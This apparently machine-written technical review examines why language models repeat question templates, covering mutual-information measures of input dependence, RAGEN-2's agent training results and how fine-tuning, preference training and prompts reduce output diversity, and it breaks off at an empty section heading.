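Suppose a model writes a question about one of four equally likely texts, each with a different main claim. Identifying the text takes 2 bits, so a question can carry at most 2 bits about which text it was written for. If the model always uses the frame "What evidence supports the claim that …?", the frame carries 0 bits. If it fills the slot with each text's own claim, the slot carries all 2 bits, so a question with a completely rigid frame can depend on its input as much as any question could. If the model instead asks "What evidence supports this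 claim?" every time, the whole question carries 0 bits.

The table compares these two models with two others on the four texts. One picks at random from four frames but always writes "this claim". The other chooses its frame to suit the argument, using one for the two texts that appeal to an expert and another for the two that use an analogy.

| How the model writes its questions | Total variety | Input dependence | Within-input variety |
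|---|---|---|---|
| One frame, the text's own claim | 2 bits | 2 bits | 0 |
| One frame, "this claim" | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Four random frames, "this claim" | 2 bits | 0 | 2 bits |
| A frame for each kind of argument, the text's own claim | 2 bits | 2 bits | 0 |

The model with random frames has as much total variety as the one with a rigid template, but its questions carry no information about the texts. Someone who looked only at the range of frames would wrongly judge it to be more responsive to the texts.

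Matching the frame to the argument doesn't increase the total information, because the claim already identified the text. It moves 1 of the 2 bits from the slot to the frame, which shows that the kind of question depends on the kind of argument. If the texts call for different questions, *I*(*X*;*F*) is a better test of critical engagement than total variety. But if all four texts were unsupported assertions, *I*(*X*;*F*) could be 0 even for a good questioner.

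A model can also be partly generic. If it names the text's claim half the time and writes "this claim" the other half, its questions carry 1 bit on average. Wang and colleagues prove a general version of this. If a share α of a model's outputs comes from a source that ignores the input, then

$$I_\alpha(X;Z) \le (1-\alpha)\, I(X;Z)$$

The source has to ignore the input in the whole output, slot included. A fixed frame with a specific slot doesn't count.

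The Qwen questions in the critical-question benchmark look much more like compressed reasoning than template collapse, its diagonal opposite in the table of regimes. Their templates had slots for the speaker and the claim, so the questions could vary across inputs. If the three runs were near-duplicates, variety within each input was low.

High input dependence shows that a model used the text, but not that it understood it. A short program could paste the first sentence of each text after "What evidence supports the claim that" and get the full 2 bits. The questions don't need to be right, either. If a model always asked about the second text's claim when shown the first, and the reverse, you could still work out which text it had seen. Similarly, the benchmark's question about Trump's "best person" misreads what he said, but it could only have come from that one debate text.

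### Finding the input that produced an output

Nobody can calculate the mutual information exactly for long pieces of text, because there are far too many possible outputs. Wang and colleagues estimate it with a matching test:

1. Take a batch of *P* inputs and have the model write *G* outputs for each.
2. For each output, calculate how probable the model would have found it under every input in the batch, including the one that really produced it.
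3. See which input gives the output its highest probability.
4. Count how often that is the true input.

In symbols, the second step gives the score

$$L_{i,k,j} = \log p_\theta(Z_{i,k} \mid X_j)$$

for the *k*th output from input *i*, scored under input *j*. If the outputs ignore the inputs, the true input wins only by chance, 1/*P* of the time. That is 1.56% for 64 inputs and 12.5% for the eight in RAGEN-2's usual training batch. An earlier version of the work, *Understanding Reasoning Collapse in Multi-Turn Agent Reinforcement Learning*, describes the same test as using each piece of reasoning as a search query for its source.

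The test needs no second model and uses outputs already generated in training. With eight inputs and 16 outputs for each, it requires 1,024 scores.

Counting wins does not measure their margin, so Wang and colleagues also compare an output's log-probability under its true input with the log of its average probability across the batch. Suppose a question has a probability of 1 in 100 under its own text and 1 in 10,000 under each of three others. The average is 0.0026, about a quarter of 0.01, so the estimate is 1.96 bits, close to the maximum of 2. If the question were equally probable under all four texts, the estimate would be 0. For training, they divide by the output's length and rescale the result, so their published scores are not in bits. In an appendix, they say that the identity serves "only as conceptual equation" and that they measure stand-ins for its terms.

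The result depends heavily on which inputs share the batch. A single word such as "sunscreen" could separate one text from seven about taxes, while eight speeches from the same debate would be harder to tell apart. In tasks with several turns, the input also includes the reasoning that the model wrote on earlier turns, so a model could make its output easy to match by repeating its own phrases while ignoring the task. Some of RAGEN-2's measures avoid this by using only the first turn.

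Calvo Figueras and Agerri did not run a test like this on their critical questions. With 34 texts, random guessing would match about 3% of questions correctly, and questions that name a specific claim should be matched far more often. A harder version would remove the slots and match the frames alone.

### What happened when RAGEN-2 trained agents

Wang and colleagues studied language models trained by reinforcement learning to carry out tasks, usually over several turns. On each turn the model writes its reasoning and then acts. The tasks included Sokoban (a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets), a navigation game, mathematics problems, web shopping and programming. Most experiments trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small model, for up to 400 rounds. In a typical round it made 16 attempts at each of eight tasks.

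In ordinary training, the share of reasoning that the test matched to its true input fell early, well before the success rate did. Within-input variety stayed high throughout, so developers who tracked only entropy would have missed the problem. Checking input dependence would have given them some warning. Checking the format was not enough either, because some runs kept almost perfect formatting despite low input dependence.

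The researchers then compared runs with different training settings using Spearman correlation, which measures how well two rankings agree on a scale from −1 to 1. Their best measure of input dependence had a correlation of +0.39 with task success, while the entropy measures had correlations between −0.11 and −0.14. Input dependence therefore tracked task success more closely, but a correlation of 0.39 accounts for only about 15% of the variation in the rankings. One setting was a filter meant to raise both input dependence and success, so the filter could have produced some of the correlation.

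An appendix to RAGEN-2 reports less favourable results. For 12 settings for choosing training data, it lists the peak success rate on Sokoban and the matching accuracy at that point. The setting with the highest success rate (45%) had the lowest matching accuracy (0.36), and the one with the lowest success rate (16%) had the highest accuracy (0.91). Across all 12, the rank correlation between the two measures is about −0.16. Twelve settings on one puzzle are too few to overturn the main result, but they show that a model's reasoning can be very specific to its input and still not help it succeed.

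Wang and colleagues also report that reasoning became shorter during training in eight experiments, and treat this as a sign of template collapse. That interpretation is harder to accept, because one of the eight used the filter that is supposed to prevent template collapse, and a model that has learned a task may need fewer words.

### Why input dependence can fall during training

RAGEN-2 explains the fall as a problem of signal and noise. In this kind of training, what matters is how each attempt's reward compares with the average for the same task:

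$$g_{\text{task}}(x) = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{g=1}^{G}\left(R_g - \bar{R}\right)\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(\tau_g \mid x)$$

Here *R<sub>g</sub>* is the reward for attempt *g*, *R̄* is the average reward, and the last factor is the change to the model that would make that attempt more likely. If eight attempts at a puzzle score 10 and eight score 0, the successes count as +5 and the failures as −5, so the model learns to reason more like the successes. If all 16 attempts score 0, every difference is 0 and the model learns nothing from the puzzle. More generally, the size of the task update has an upper limit proportional to the standard deviation of the rewards.

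The training also includes two terms that don't depend on reward. The KL penalty discourages the model from moving away from its starting point, and the entropy bonus encourages it to stay random. On a task where every attempt gets about the same reward, these terms make up most of the update. The entropy bonus can then increase within-input variety more than total variety, and by the identity, input dependence falls by the difference. For example, if within-input variety rises by 1 bit and total variety by half a bit, input dependence falls by half a bit.

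The KL penalty fits this account less well. Wang and colleagues themselves prove that a model that stays close enough to its starting point keeps roughly the input dependence it started with. A strong penalty should therefore slow the drift towards generic reasoning, unless the reasoning was generic from the start.

To test the account, they sorted tasks by reward variance and measured the updates. Task updates were larger when variance was higher, while the other two terms contributed about the same amount regardless of variance. They then trained four models on Sokoban, each on one quarter of the tasks.

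| Tasks used for training | Success rate | Input dependence | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest reward variance | 21.1% | 0.95 | 2.02 |
| Second quarter | 19.5% | 0.93 | 1.53 |
| Third quarter | 10.7% | 0.81 | 1.41 |
| Lowest reward variance | 11.0% | 0.73 | 1.87 |

Training on low-variance tasks reduced both success and input dependence, although success did not fall at every step, contrary to the paper's claim. The lower success rate is weak evidence for this account, because almost any theory predicts that a model will learn little from tasks where all its attempts score the same. The fall in input dependence is better evidence. Entropy showed no clear pattern.

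The remedy is to skip the uninformative tasks. In each round, the training software ranks the tasks by reward variance and keeps the top ones until they account for, say, 90% of the total. If the eight variances were 6, 5, 4, 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 and 0, it would keep the first three tasks. In the main experiment, this raised the average peak success rate over four kinds of task from 67.6% to 74.5%. The average also rose with every other model and training method tested, though results on some individual tasks got slightly worse. The filter depends on reward differences that reflect the quality of the attempts. When the researchers made the navigation game 80% to 100% random, the filter's advantage disappeared.

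They also tried keeping every task but using only the best and worst attempts at each. On Sokoban, success rose from 12.9% to 16.8%, while measured input dependence dropped from 0.83 to 0.20. Filtering by task raised success to 23.6% and input dependence to 1.80. So performance improved both when reasoning became more generic and when it became more specific to the input.

The models in these experiments were small, mostly with 3 billion parameters and rarely more than 7 billion, and were still learning to act in games and other tasks. The Qwen models in the critical-question benchmark have 7 and 72 billion parameters, had finished training, and were writing questions about debates. RAGEN-2 included a 3-billion-parameter model from the same Qwen2.5-VL family but trained it on Sokoban and the navigation game, so we can't infer from the results how the released versions came to prefer "What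 evidence".

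## How training makes some wordings dominate

To explain question templates, a study has to show that training makes a model's answers to different texts alike. Most research on training instead measures within-input variety, or how much a model's answers to the same text differ. A model can give nearly the same answer to one text every time and still word its questions about other texts quite differently.

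### Patterns from raw text

Models pick up many of their repeated patterns before any instruction tuning. Shaib and colleagues could check this for OLMo-7B because its developers published the pretraining data. They randomly sampled 10 billion tokens, tagged each word with its part of speech, and listed the 50,000 most common sequences of six tags. The list contained 75% of the syntactic templates in OLMo's output but only 34% of randomly chosen sequences that were not templates. The templates also tended to be much more common in the data, with a median rank of about 338, compared with 9,651 for the other sequences.

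The researchers also tested copies of the model saved during training, called checkpoints. By the first checkpoint, after 4 billion tokens, text that matched a template was already easier for OLMo to predict than other text. Its average perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts a text, was about 200 for templated text and 500 for other text. Templated text stayed easier to predict for the rest of pretraining.

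These results date from 2024. The first partly follows from the definition of a template, because a tag sequence that is common in one collection of English is likely to be common in another. The most frequent sequences in human summaries would be a better comparison, and they might match the pretraining data just as well. The paper is also inconsistent about what it compared. Its abstract gives nearly the same figures, 76% and 35%, but attributes the second to human-written text.

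This finding concerns repetition across different inputs, since a syntactic template has to recur across a set of texts. But it only explains why a model can produce a frame such as "What evidence supports the claim that". Raw text also contains many questions that start "How do we know", "Compared with what" or "Says who", so something else must explain why a model uses one wording more than the others.

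### Fitting narrow examples

Fine-tuning makes the example answers more probable by minimising

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log q(y_i \mid x_i)$$

where *q*(*y*|*x*) is the probability the model gives to example answer *y* for input *x*, and *N* is the number of examples. Suppose 80% of the example questions open with "What evidence" and 20% with "How does". The loss on the opening words is lowest, at 0.50, when the model also uses "What evidence" 80% of the time. At 95% the loss rises to 0.64, because the model is now badly wrong about the other examples. So fine-tuning tends to copy the proportions in its data. A model that started at 60% moves up to 80%, and one that started at 95% moves down.

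Developers often have another model, called a teacher, write the training examples. If the teacher opens 95% of its questions with "What evidence", the model trained on them, called the student, will learn to do the same. Adding an equal number of examples from a teacher that uses this opening only 5% of the time would reduce its share of the training questions to 50%.

Training can produce question templates most directly through fine-tuning examples whose questions open the same way whatever the text is about. A model fits such examples best by using that opening regardless of the text. The developers of the Qwen and Claude models haven't published their fine-tuning examples, so outsiders can't check whether the templates were in them.

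Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, show that fine-tuning can also increase variety. They use the collision probability, which is the chance that two independent answers to the same prompt are identical:

$$C(q) = \sum_{a} q(a)^2$$

Suppose people split their openings 60 to 40 and a model splits its openings 90 to 10. The collision probability is 0.36 + 0.16 = 0.52 for the people and 0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82 for the model. Dividing the model's figure by the people's gives a ratio of about 1.6, and any ratio above 1 means that the model repeats itself more than the people do. For longer answers, the researchers use a similarity score instead of exact matches.

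A small training set can cause some collapse by chance. Suppose people split two openings evenly, and two models trained on small samples end up at 70 to 30 and 30 to 70. On average the models are right, but each has a collision probability of 0.58, higher than the true 0.50. A model that was too varied before training can offset this, so the error can go either way. Skobelev and colleagues also prove that it has to shrink as the model fits the data better:

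$$|C(p) - C(q)| \le \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q)}$$

Here *p* is the target distribution, and the KL divergence measures how much worse the model predicts the target data than a perfect model would. If the divergence is 0.01, the collision probabilities can differ by at most 0.1.

The researchers fine-tuned four small instruction-tuned models on answers to three large social surveys. Three of the four started with median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9, and with enough survey data all four came close to 1. On a collection of human solutions to programming problems, the models' ratios started between 0.74 and 1.64, and fine-tuning moved them towards 1. So this training method doesn't have to reduce variety if the examples are as varied as the people who wrote them.

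In *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026) found that models that fitted the fine-tuning data more closely wrote less varied stories, and that adding more examples reduced the variety further. This is compatible with the apparently opposite result from Skobelev and colleagues because the two papers used different data. In both cases a better fit brought the model closer to its examples, but Skobelev and colleagues used answers from thousands of different people, while Springer and colleagues used instruction data that were much less varied than the pretraining text.

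Larger models can fit a narrow set of examples more tightly, which could explain why they lose more variety. Springer and colleagues compared raw and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5 models, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, and Llama 3 models, from 1 to 70 billion. Each model wrote many stories starting "Once upon a time". Another model labelled eight features of each story, such as its location, genre and main character's name, and the researchers calculated the average entropy of the labels.

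Larger raw models wrote more varied stories than smaller ones, but larger instruction-tuned models wrote less varied ones, so the gap between raw and tuned models grew with size. Asking for several different stories at once narrowed the gap but didn't close it. With this prompt, the larger Llama models were no longer less varied than the smaller ones. NoveltyBench, an earlier benchmark, had reported the same decline in variety with size for ordinary prompts.

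The official instruction-tuned models had also gone through preference training, so the comparison by size can't show that fine-tuning alone was responsible. The trend also doesn't appear in the critical-question benchmark, where the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL model produced slightly more varied questions than the 7-billion one on both diversity measures, though these measures are about wording.

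### Lighthouse keepers

A model can favour something that was rare in its training data. For *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) had four current models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Allen Institute for AI write 20,000 stories, using five versions of the prompt "Write a story". Of these stories, 88.3% contained at least one of 11 words, including "Elias", "Mara", "keeper" and "lighthouse", and half had a lighthouse.

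"Elias" was about 900 times as frequent in these stories as in recent English novels. The 11 words were also rare in OLMo 3's pretraining data, all of which is public. Of the 78,958 stories in OLMo 3's later training data, only 3,053 contained one of the words. The share was 3.0% in the fine-tuning data, 8.0% in the preference data (counting only the preferred answers) and 10.9% in the reinforcement learning data.

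Hamilton and Mimno conclude that models don't simply copy the most common patterns in their data. But the words' frequency across all the training stories may be the wrong baseline, because many of those stories were fan fiction about existing characters. Models learn little from fan fiction requests about how to respond to "Write a story". The better baseline is the words' frequency in answers to similarly open requests, which could be much higher. The researchers speculate that training steers models away from adult content and copyrighted characters, which would leave the lighthouse stories as a safe choice.

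*Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) describes this study as tracing the pattern all the way to its source documents. That claim is too strong, because Hamilton and Mimno counted words in the data and didn't retrain a model without the 3,053 stories. Their results also come from repeated answers to essentially one prompt. Elias might appear much less often if each prompt gave the model a different plot.

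### Why raters might reward familiar wording

Preference training could narrow a model's answers even when the examples it learned from were varied. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) attribute this to typicality bias, the tendency of people who rate answers to prefer familiar text. They cite psychology research showing that people like things more after repeated exposure and tend to judge text as more truthful when it is easy to process.

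Their model treats the reward for an answer as its real quality plus a bonus for being typical:

$$r(y) = v(y) + \alpha \log p_0(y) + \epsilon$$

Here *r*(*y*) is the reward for answer *y* to a given prompt, and *v*(*y*) is the answer's real quality. The raw model from before preference training gives the answer a probability of *p*<sub>0</sub>(*y*), which stands in for how typical the answer is. The weight α sets the size of the bonus, and ε is noise that is the same for every answer to a prompt. Preference training then looks for the model *p* that maximises

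$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p}\left[r(y)\right] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, p_0)$$

where β sets how strongly the KL penalty keeps the model close to its starting point. The known solution multiplies each answer's original probability by an exponential of its reward:

$$p(y) \propto p_0(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

Putting the biased reward into this solution gives an extra factor of exp((α/β) log *p*<sub>0</sub>), which is just *p*<sub>0</sub> raised to the power α/β. The noise cancels out. With γ standing for 1 + α/β, the result is

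$$p(y) \propto p_0(y)^{\gamma}\, e^{v(y)/\beta}$$

When several answers are equally good, the last factor is the same for all of them, and the trained model raises the original probabilities to the power γ. Suppose two equally good questions have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and α is twice β, so that γ is 3. Cubing these gives 0.216 and 0.064, and dividing each by their sum gives 0.77 and 0.23. Sampling from the original model at a temperature of one third would give the same result if these were the only two possible answers.

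This means that a small bias can make one wording dominate, even if raters see nothing wrong with the others. Among equally good answers, the raw model's most probable answer stays the most probable. Typicality bias therefore can't easily explain Elias, a name that was rare in the raw text, unless fine-tuning first made it common. In practice, preference training usually starts from a fine-tuned model. If raters still favour text that is typical of the raw model's output, the result is the fine-tuned model's probabilities multiplied by the raw model's probabilities raised to the power α/β, which is no longer a power of one distribution.

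#### The evidence for typicality bias

The main evidence comes from HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers for both correctness and helpfulness. *Verbalized Sampling* compares 6,874 pairs of answers that had the same prompt and equal correctness ratings, and finds that people tended to rate the more typical answer as more helpful. The estimated effect of typicality, α, was 0.57 using one large base model to measure typicality and 0.65 using another, each with a standard error of about 0.07. An answer that was one standard deviation more typical had 1.42 to 1.47 times the odds of getting the higher helpfulness rating.

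Among equally correct answers, one may still be clearer or more complete, and clear writing is often easier to predict. Some of the measured bias could therefore be a reasonable preference for better answers.

The estimate also can't go straight into the formula, because it uses the average log-probability per token, while the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer. If β is 0.1, using 0.57 directly gives a γ of 6.7, which would turn a 60–40 split into 94–6. But in a 12-token question, a weight of 0.57 on the average is a weight of 0.0475 on the total, which gives a γ of about 1.5 and a split of 65–35. The HelpSteer result supports the direction of the effect, but the effect may be modest for a short question.

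A second test used 2,500 pairs of preferred and rejected answers from each of four preference datasets. Five raw models gave the preferred answer a higher probability than the rejected one between 51.6% and 61.7% of the time, when chance would be 50%. This is weaker evidence because the preferred answers may simply have been better. GPT-4 chose the preferred answers in one of the datasets, so that result isn't evidence of human taste.

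Training can also add a bias that the raters didn't have. Reward models learn to predict people's ratings and are then used in place of human raters. *One Bias After Another* (2026) suggests that some reward models give higher scores to text in the style of particular language models, perhaps because so many of the answers in common preference datasets came from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families.

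#### A test on stories

If preference training rewards typical text, a model's writing should become more predictable during that training. In *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026) followed two open model families, OLMo-2 and Zephyr, from the raw model through fine-tuning and direct preference optimisation (DPO). DPO is a form of preference training that learns from pairs of better and worse answers, without a separate reward model. At each stage, the models wrote 20 stories for each of ten prompts, and the researchers used the other family's raw model to measure how surprising each story was.

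| Stage that wrote the stories | OLMo-2: change in surprise | Zephyr: change in surprise |
|---|---|---|
| After fine-tuning | −9.2% | −24.9% |
| After DPO | −7.0% | −24.0% |

The changes are measured against stories from the raw model. Almost all of the change came with fine-tuning, and DPO slightly reversed it. This is a problem for the typicality argument, especially because Zephyr's preference data came from UltraFeedback, one of the four datasets in which *Verbalized Sampling* finds a bias.

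However, stories written after DPO were more predictable to each family's own final model than those written after fine-tuning. DPO may have moved the models towards a house style that another family's models wouldn't predict well. Predictability also doesn't measure variety, because ten stories can each be hard to predict and still be alike.

The same models also judged which of two stories was better. Training barely changed their preference for predictable stories. The best estimate of the shift was less than one percentage point, though it could have been as large as about five points for the most different pairs. So when a model replaces human raters, its preferences don't necessarily narrow as much as its writing does. The study didn't test typicality bias in people, so it doesn't refute it.

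### Where the Olmo 3 models lost variety

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, give the most detailed account of what each stage contributes. They tested 13 versions of Olmo 3, all with 7 billion parameters, on 15 tasks including summarisation, mathematics, programming and creative writing. The versions came from three lines of training that started with the same raw model:

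- **Think** learned to reason at length before answering. Its 2.3 million fine-tuning examples came from only two teachers. DPO and reinforcement learning followed.
- **Instruct** started from the fine-tuned Think model and continued with 2.2 million examples from a wider range of sources, without the written reasoning. It then went through the same later stages.
- **RL-Zero** skipped fine-tuning and DPO and went straight to reinforcement learning.

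Each model answered every prompt 16 times at the same temperature, so differences in sampling settings can't explain the results. The researchers used four measures of variety. One counted distinct word sequences, corrected for length, and another used a classifier to check whether answers contradicted each other. The main measure turned each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning, *e*, and averaged the distance between every pair of answers:

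$$D = 1 - \frac{2}{K(K-1)}\sum_{i<j} \cos(e_i, e_j)$$

With *K* = 16 answers, there are 120 pairs. A score of 0 means all the answers had the same meaning. The fourth measure, the Vendi score, uses the same lists of numbers to estimate how many really different answers there were.

The table shows how much of the raw model's variety of meaning each stage removed or restored, as an average over the 15 tasks.

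| Line | Fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62% | −4% | +4% | 38% |
| Instruct | −38% | −23% | −5% | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7% | 93% |

The Think model lost nearly all its variety during fine-tuning, while the Instruct model also lost a lot during DPO. The most likely reason is that Think's fine-tuning data came from two teachers, which cover a narrow range of answers, so little variety was left for DPO to remove. Further fine-tuning on more varied examples restored about 40% of what Think had lost, which fits the finding by Skobelev and colleagues that fine-tuning can either reduce or increase variety.

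This may also settle a disagreement about which training stage reduces variety. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* cites work by Liu in which fine-tuning preserved variety and DPO reduced it, the opposite of what happened to Think. The two results can both be right if Liu's models were fine-tuned on more varied examples. But the Olmo 3 comparison can't isolate the effect of the data, because Instruct also differed from Think in its starting point and answer format, and nobody trained the same model on two teachers and then on ten. The two lines also ended with about the same variety, so better fine-tuning data may only delay the loss if the later stages stay the same.

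Karouzos and colleagues also asked whether the lost answers were worth keeping. On some tasks, they could separate the removal of wrong answers from a narrowing among correct ones. Narrowing among correct answers made up less than 10% of the loss on one programming test, but 83% on a test of following precise instructions. In critical-question generation, an Invalid question is the equivalent of a wrong answer, so a model that stopped writing Invalid questions would become less varied and better at the task.

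There is a similar trade-off in creative writing. The final Think and Instruct models lost about 63% of the raw model's variety, but a model judging the stories chose theirs over the raw model's more than 97% of the time. RL-Zero kept its variety but solved only 50% to 61% of a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 93% for Think and 80% for Instruct.

The repetition in this study is almost the reverse of a question template, in which the Qwen models put different content into the same words. The models in this study expressed the same content in different words, so variety of meaning fell while word-level variety stayed level or rose. In creative writing, Think's score for distinct word sequences rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while its score for variety of meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. Reinforcement learning comes closer to producing templates, because at that stage wording became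 more uniform on nearly every task and Think's variety of meaning rose slightly.

### From one text to many

All of the Olmo 3 measures compare answers to the same prompt, as do the main results from Skobelev and colleagues and Springer and colleagues. In *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (2023), Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues also compared answers to different prompts. They found that in summarisation, reinforcement learning from human feedback made answers more alike, both for the same text and across different texts. They found no meaningful difference when models followed general instructions. The models are old, but summarisation resembles the critical-question task in that the model gets a new text each time. The summarisation result is the most direct evidence that preference training can make answers to different inputs more alike.

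The typicality formula shows how narrowing on each input could lead to narrowing across inputs. The formula applies to each input separately, so the effect across texts depends on whether the same wording is the most likely for each one. Suppose a model opens its question with "What evidence" 60% of the time and "How does" 40% of the time, whichever of the benchmark's 34 texts it gets. If it writes one question per text, about 20 will open with "What evidence". Cubing the probabilities and rescaling them raises that to about 26, which makes a slight general preference look like a template.

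Suppose that "What evidence" is the 60% favourite for half the texts and "How does" is the 60% favourite for the other half. Cubing the probabilities raises each favourite to 77%, but the openings still split evenly over all the texts. The frame now carries 0.22 bits of information about the text instead of 0.03. So the same training can reduce the variety of openings for each text and make the choice of frame depend more on the text. Sharpening produces one dominant frame only if the model already leaned towards that frame for most texts.

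Em dashes are one wording habit that persists across inputs. *The Last Fingerprint* (2026) reports that models from different developers use them at very different rates. Llama models produce none, while DeepSeek V3 uses many. If raw text were the only cause, models trained on similar text should have similar habits. The paper suggests that raw text supplies the tendency and later training sets its strength, which could plausibly explain "What evidence" too. But the developers differ in many ways, including their fine-tuning data and default instructions, so the comparison can't show which stage matters.

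### Training that keeps more variety

Springer and colleagues try to separate what an answer is about from how the model writes it. Their method, annotation-anchored training, has three steps:

1. During pretraining, put a short description in front of each document, listing things like its topic, field and main characters. The model learns to write descriptions as varied as the documents.
2. During fine-tuning, put a description between each prompt and its example answer, but train only on the answer. The model learns how to answer without directly learning to prefer the descriptions in the fine-tuning data.
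3. When someone uses the model, it first writes a description and then an answer to match.

If *z* is the description, the aim is for the model's answers to follow

$$P(y \mid x) = \sum_{z} R(z \mid x)\, Q^*(y \mid x, z)$$

where *R* is the varied choice of content from pretraining and *Q*\* is the way of answering from fine-tuning. Ordinary fine-tuning would replace both. In the story test, a 2.5-billion-parameter model trained like this closed about 85% of the gap in variety between an ordinary fine-tuned model and a raw one. The remaining 15% is roughly a sixth of the gap, which fits the paper's claim of up to six times less collapse. The method also increased variety on three other benchmarks, and its models became more varied with size.

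The method needs descriptions in the pretraining data, so developers can't use it to repair a finished model. It also might not remove a question template. For a debate text, the description could name the weakness to probe, such as a poor analogy or a lack of evidence, and the model might choose among these weaknesses more evenly. But the wording would still come from fine-tuning, so if the fine-tuning examples always used the same template to ask about evidence, the model would too.

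Other methods change the preference data or the training goal. The survey *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) lists several. DivPO selects preferred answers that are both good and rare, Spectrum Tuning trains on many valid outputs, and CRPO rewards novelty and surprise as well as usefulness. *Quality-constrained Entropy Maximization Policy Optimization for LLM Diversity* (2026) maximises entropy while requiring the answers to stay good. On MT-Bench, a set of general conversation tasks, this method increased variety over ordinary preference training for every model tested, without lowering quality. SPL, an older method in the same comparison, was less reliable. With one Llama model, it produced the least varied answers of any method, and their quality was below the starting model's.

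*Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) adds a reward for exploring unfamiliar outputs. In summarisation, this increased variety over ordinary preference training by 16.7% for a Gemma model with 2 billion parameters, but only 6.2% for one with 7 billion. For two small Llama models, the gains were 18.3% for the smaller and 14.4% for the larger. Current models are far larger than any of these, so the method may help them less.

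A method that compares answers to the same prompt does not penalize a model for reusing a frame from other texts. A question that is rare among the answers about one text could even become the new template if training rewarded it on every text. Curiosity rewards may work better, because they are usually higher when a second network predicts the model's output poorly, and that network learns from all the prompts. The reward for a frame that appeared on every text would soon fall as the frame became predictable. But it would fall even if the frame was right for each text, so the model might stop asking a good question just because it had asked it before.

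## How prompts and sampling settings cause or undo repetition

Changing the prompt or sampling settings doesn't change the trained model. If such a change makes a question template disappear, the model could already write other questions, and at least part of the repetition came from the original prompt or settings.

### One text at a time

Each model in the critical-question benchmark received one text per call, so its input didn't show which question frames it had already used on other texts. A fact-checker working through all 34 texts would probably notice after ten that they kept asking for evidence, and might try a different kind of question.

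A model can end up repeating a template because it always picks the question most likely to be Useful. Suppose (these numbers are invented) that a question about evidence is Useful for 60% of texts, and that the best alternative tailored to the text, such as asking whether an analogy holds, is Useful for 55%. A model that can't tell which texts suit which question, and always picks the one with the higher rate, will ask for evidence all 34 times and succeed 60% of the time. Making it alternate between the two would vary its questions but lower its success rate to 57.5%.

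If the model can tell the texts apart, the result depends on how often both questions work on the same text.

| Overlap between the two | Only evidence works | Only the alternative works | Both work | Neither works | Best possible success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As small as possible | 45% | 40% | 15% | 0% | 100% |
| What chance would give | 27% | 22% | 33% | 18% | 82% |
| As large as possible | 5% | 0% | 55% | 40% | 60% |

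If the evidence question and the alternative both work on the same text only as often as chance predicts, a perfect judge of which question suits each text would use the alternative at least 22% of the time and raise its success rate from 60% to 82%. If the overlap is as large as possible, the alternative never works where the evidence question fails, so even a perfect judge could ask for evidence every time.

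A model with partial knowledge may also repeat itself. Suppose it can sort the texts into two equal groups. In the first, the evidence question is Useful for 62% of texts and the alternative for 53%. In the second, the figures are 58% and 57%. The model has detected a real difference between the texts, but the evidence question is still more likely to be Useful in both groups. If the figures were 70% and 45% in the first group, and 50% and 65% in the second, the model would switch questions for half the texts and succeed 67.5% of the time.

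So repetition could mean that a model can't tell when another question would work better. This limitation isn't necessarily a failure to understand the text, because the model also has to predict what annotators will find Useful, and the professionals agreed only moderately. The example also assumes that training has made the model favour questions that usually work. This is plausible, but nobody has shown it for these models.

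Researchers could test the effect of separate calls by including the model's earlier questions in each new prompt and asking it not to reuse their wording. If the frames then varied and the questions were just as Useful, separate calls would explain much of the repetition. Calvo Figueras and Agerri didn't try this.

### The benchmark's instructions

The benchmark's prompt probably makes questions about evidence more likely. Asking for evidence about a claim in the text is an easy way to follow the prompt's rules, one of which bans explaining why a question is relevant.

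Many standard critical questions are harder to fit to the rules. Calvo Figueras and Agerri illustrate the argument from analogy with someone who went without sunscreen yesterday, was fine, and concludes that you don't need it today. Their critical questions include whether the weather will be similar and whether your skin is like the speaker's. The argument mentions neither weather nor skin, so on a strict reading both questions break the rule against new concepts. The ban on explanations makes them riskier, because the model can't explain why skin matters.

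This is only an inference from the prompt's wording, and it doesn't fit all the evidence. The prompt discourages bringing in things the speaker left out, but the other Qwen template, "How does {speaker} address {related matter}?", invites the model to do so.

A prompt ablation could settle whether the prompt causes the repetition. Researchers would remove one instruction at a time, keep the model and temperature fixed, and count how many questions still fit the templates. Some of the data may already exist. While choosing a scoring method, Calvo Figueras and Agerri gave Qwen2.5-VL-72B a shorter prompt that asked for three or more critical questions without explanations but had none of the longer prompt's other rules. They don't report how many of those questions followed a template. If far fewer than half did, the longer prompt would be the most likely cause.

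*Structured Output Collapses Answer Diversity Across 44 Language Models* (2026) reports that models chose from a smaller range of valid answers when a prompt asked for structured output, although no software enforced the format.

The same prompt can also cause much more repetition in one model than in another. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) gave one mathematics prompt to two small models of the same size. Of 10,000 outputs from Qwen 3, 7,619 started with "Problem:", while SmolLM2 produced 1,897 different openings. But in a sample of 1,000 outputs from each, Qwen 3 always wrote a separate problem and solution, and only 68% of SmolLM2's outputs had a complete solution. Some of SmolLM2's variety may have come from doing the task badly.

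The prompt may still explain much of the repetition, even though eight of the eleven benchmark models got the same prompt and repeated themselves far less. It could push every model towards evidence questions but have the most effect on those that follow it most closely. However, GPT-4o matched the larger Qwen model for usefulness and had the highest n-gram diversity of all, so following the prompt closely doesn't have to produce templates.

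### Chat formatting

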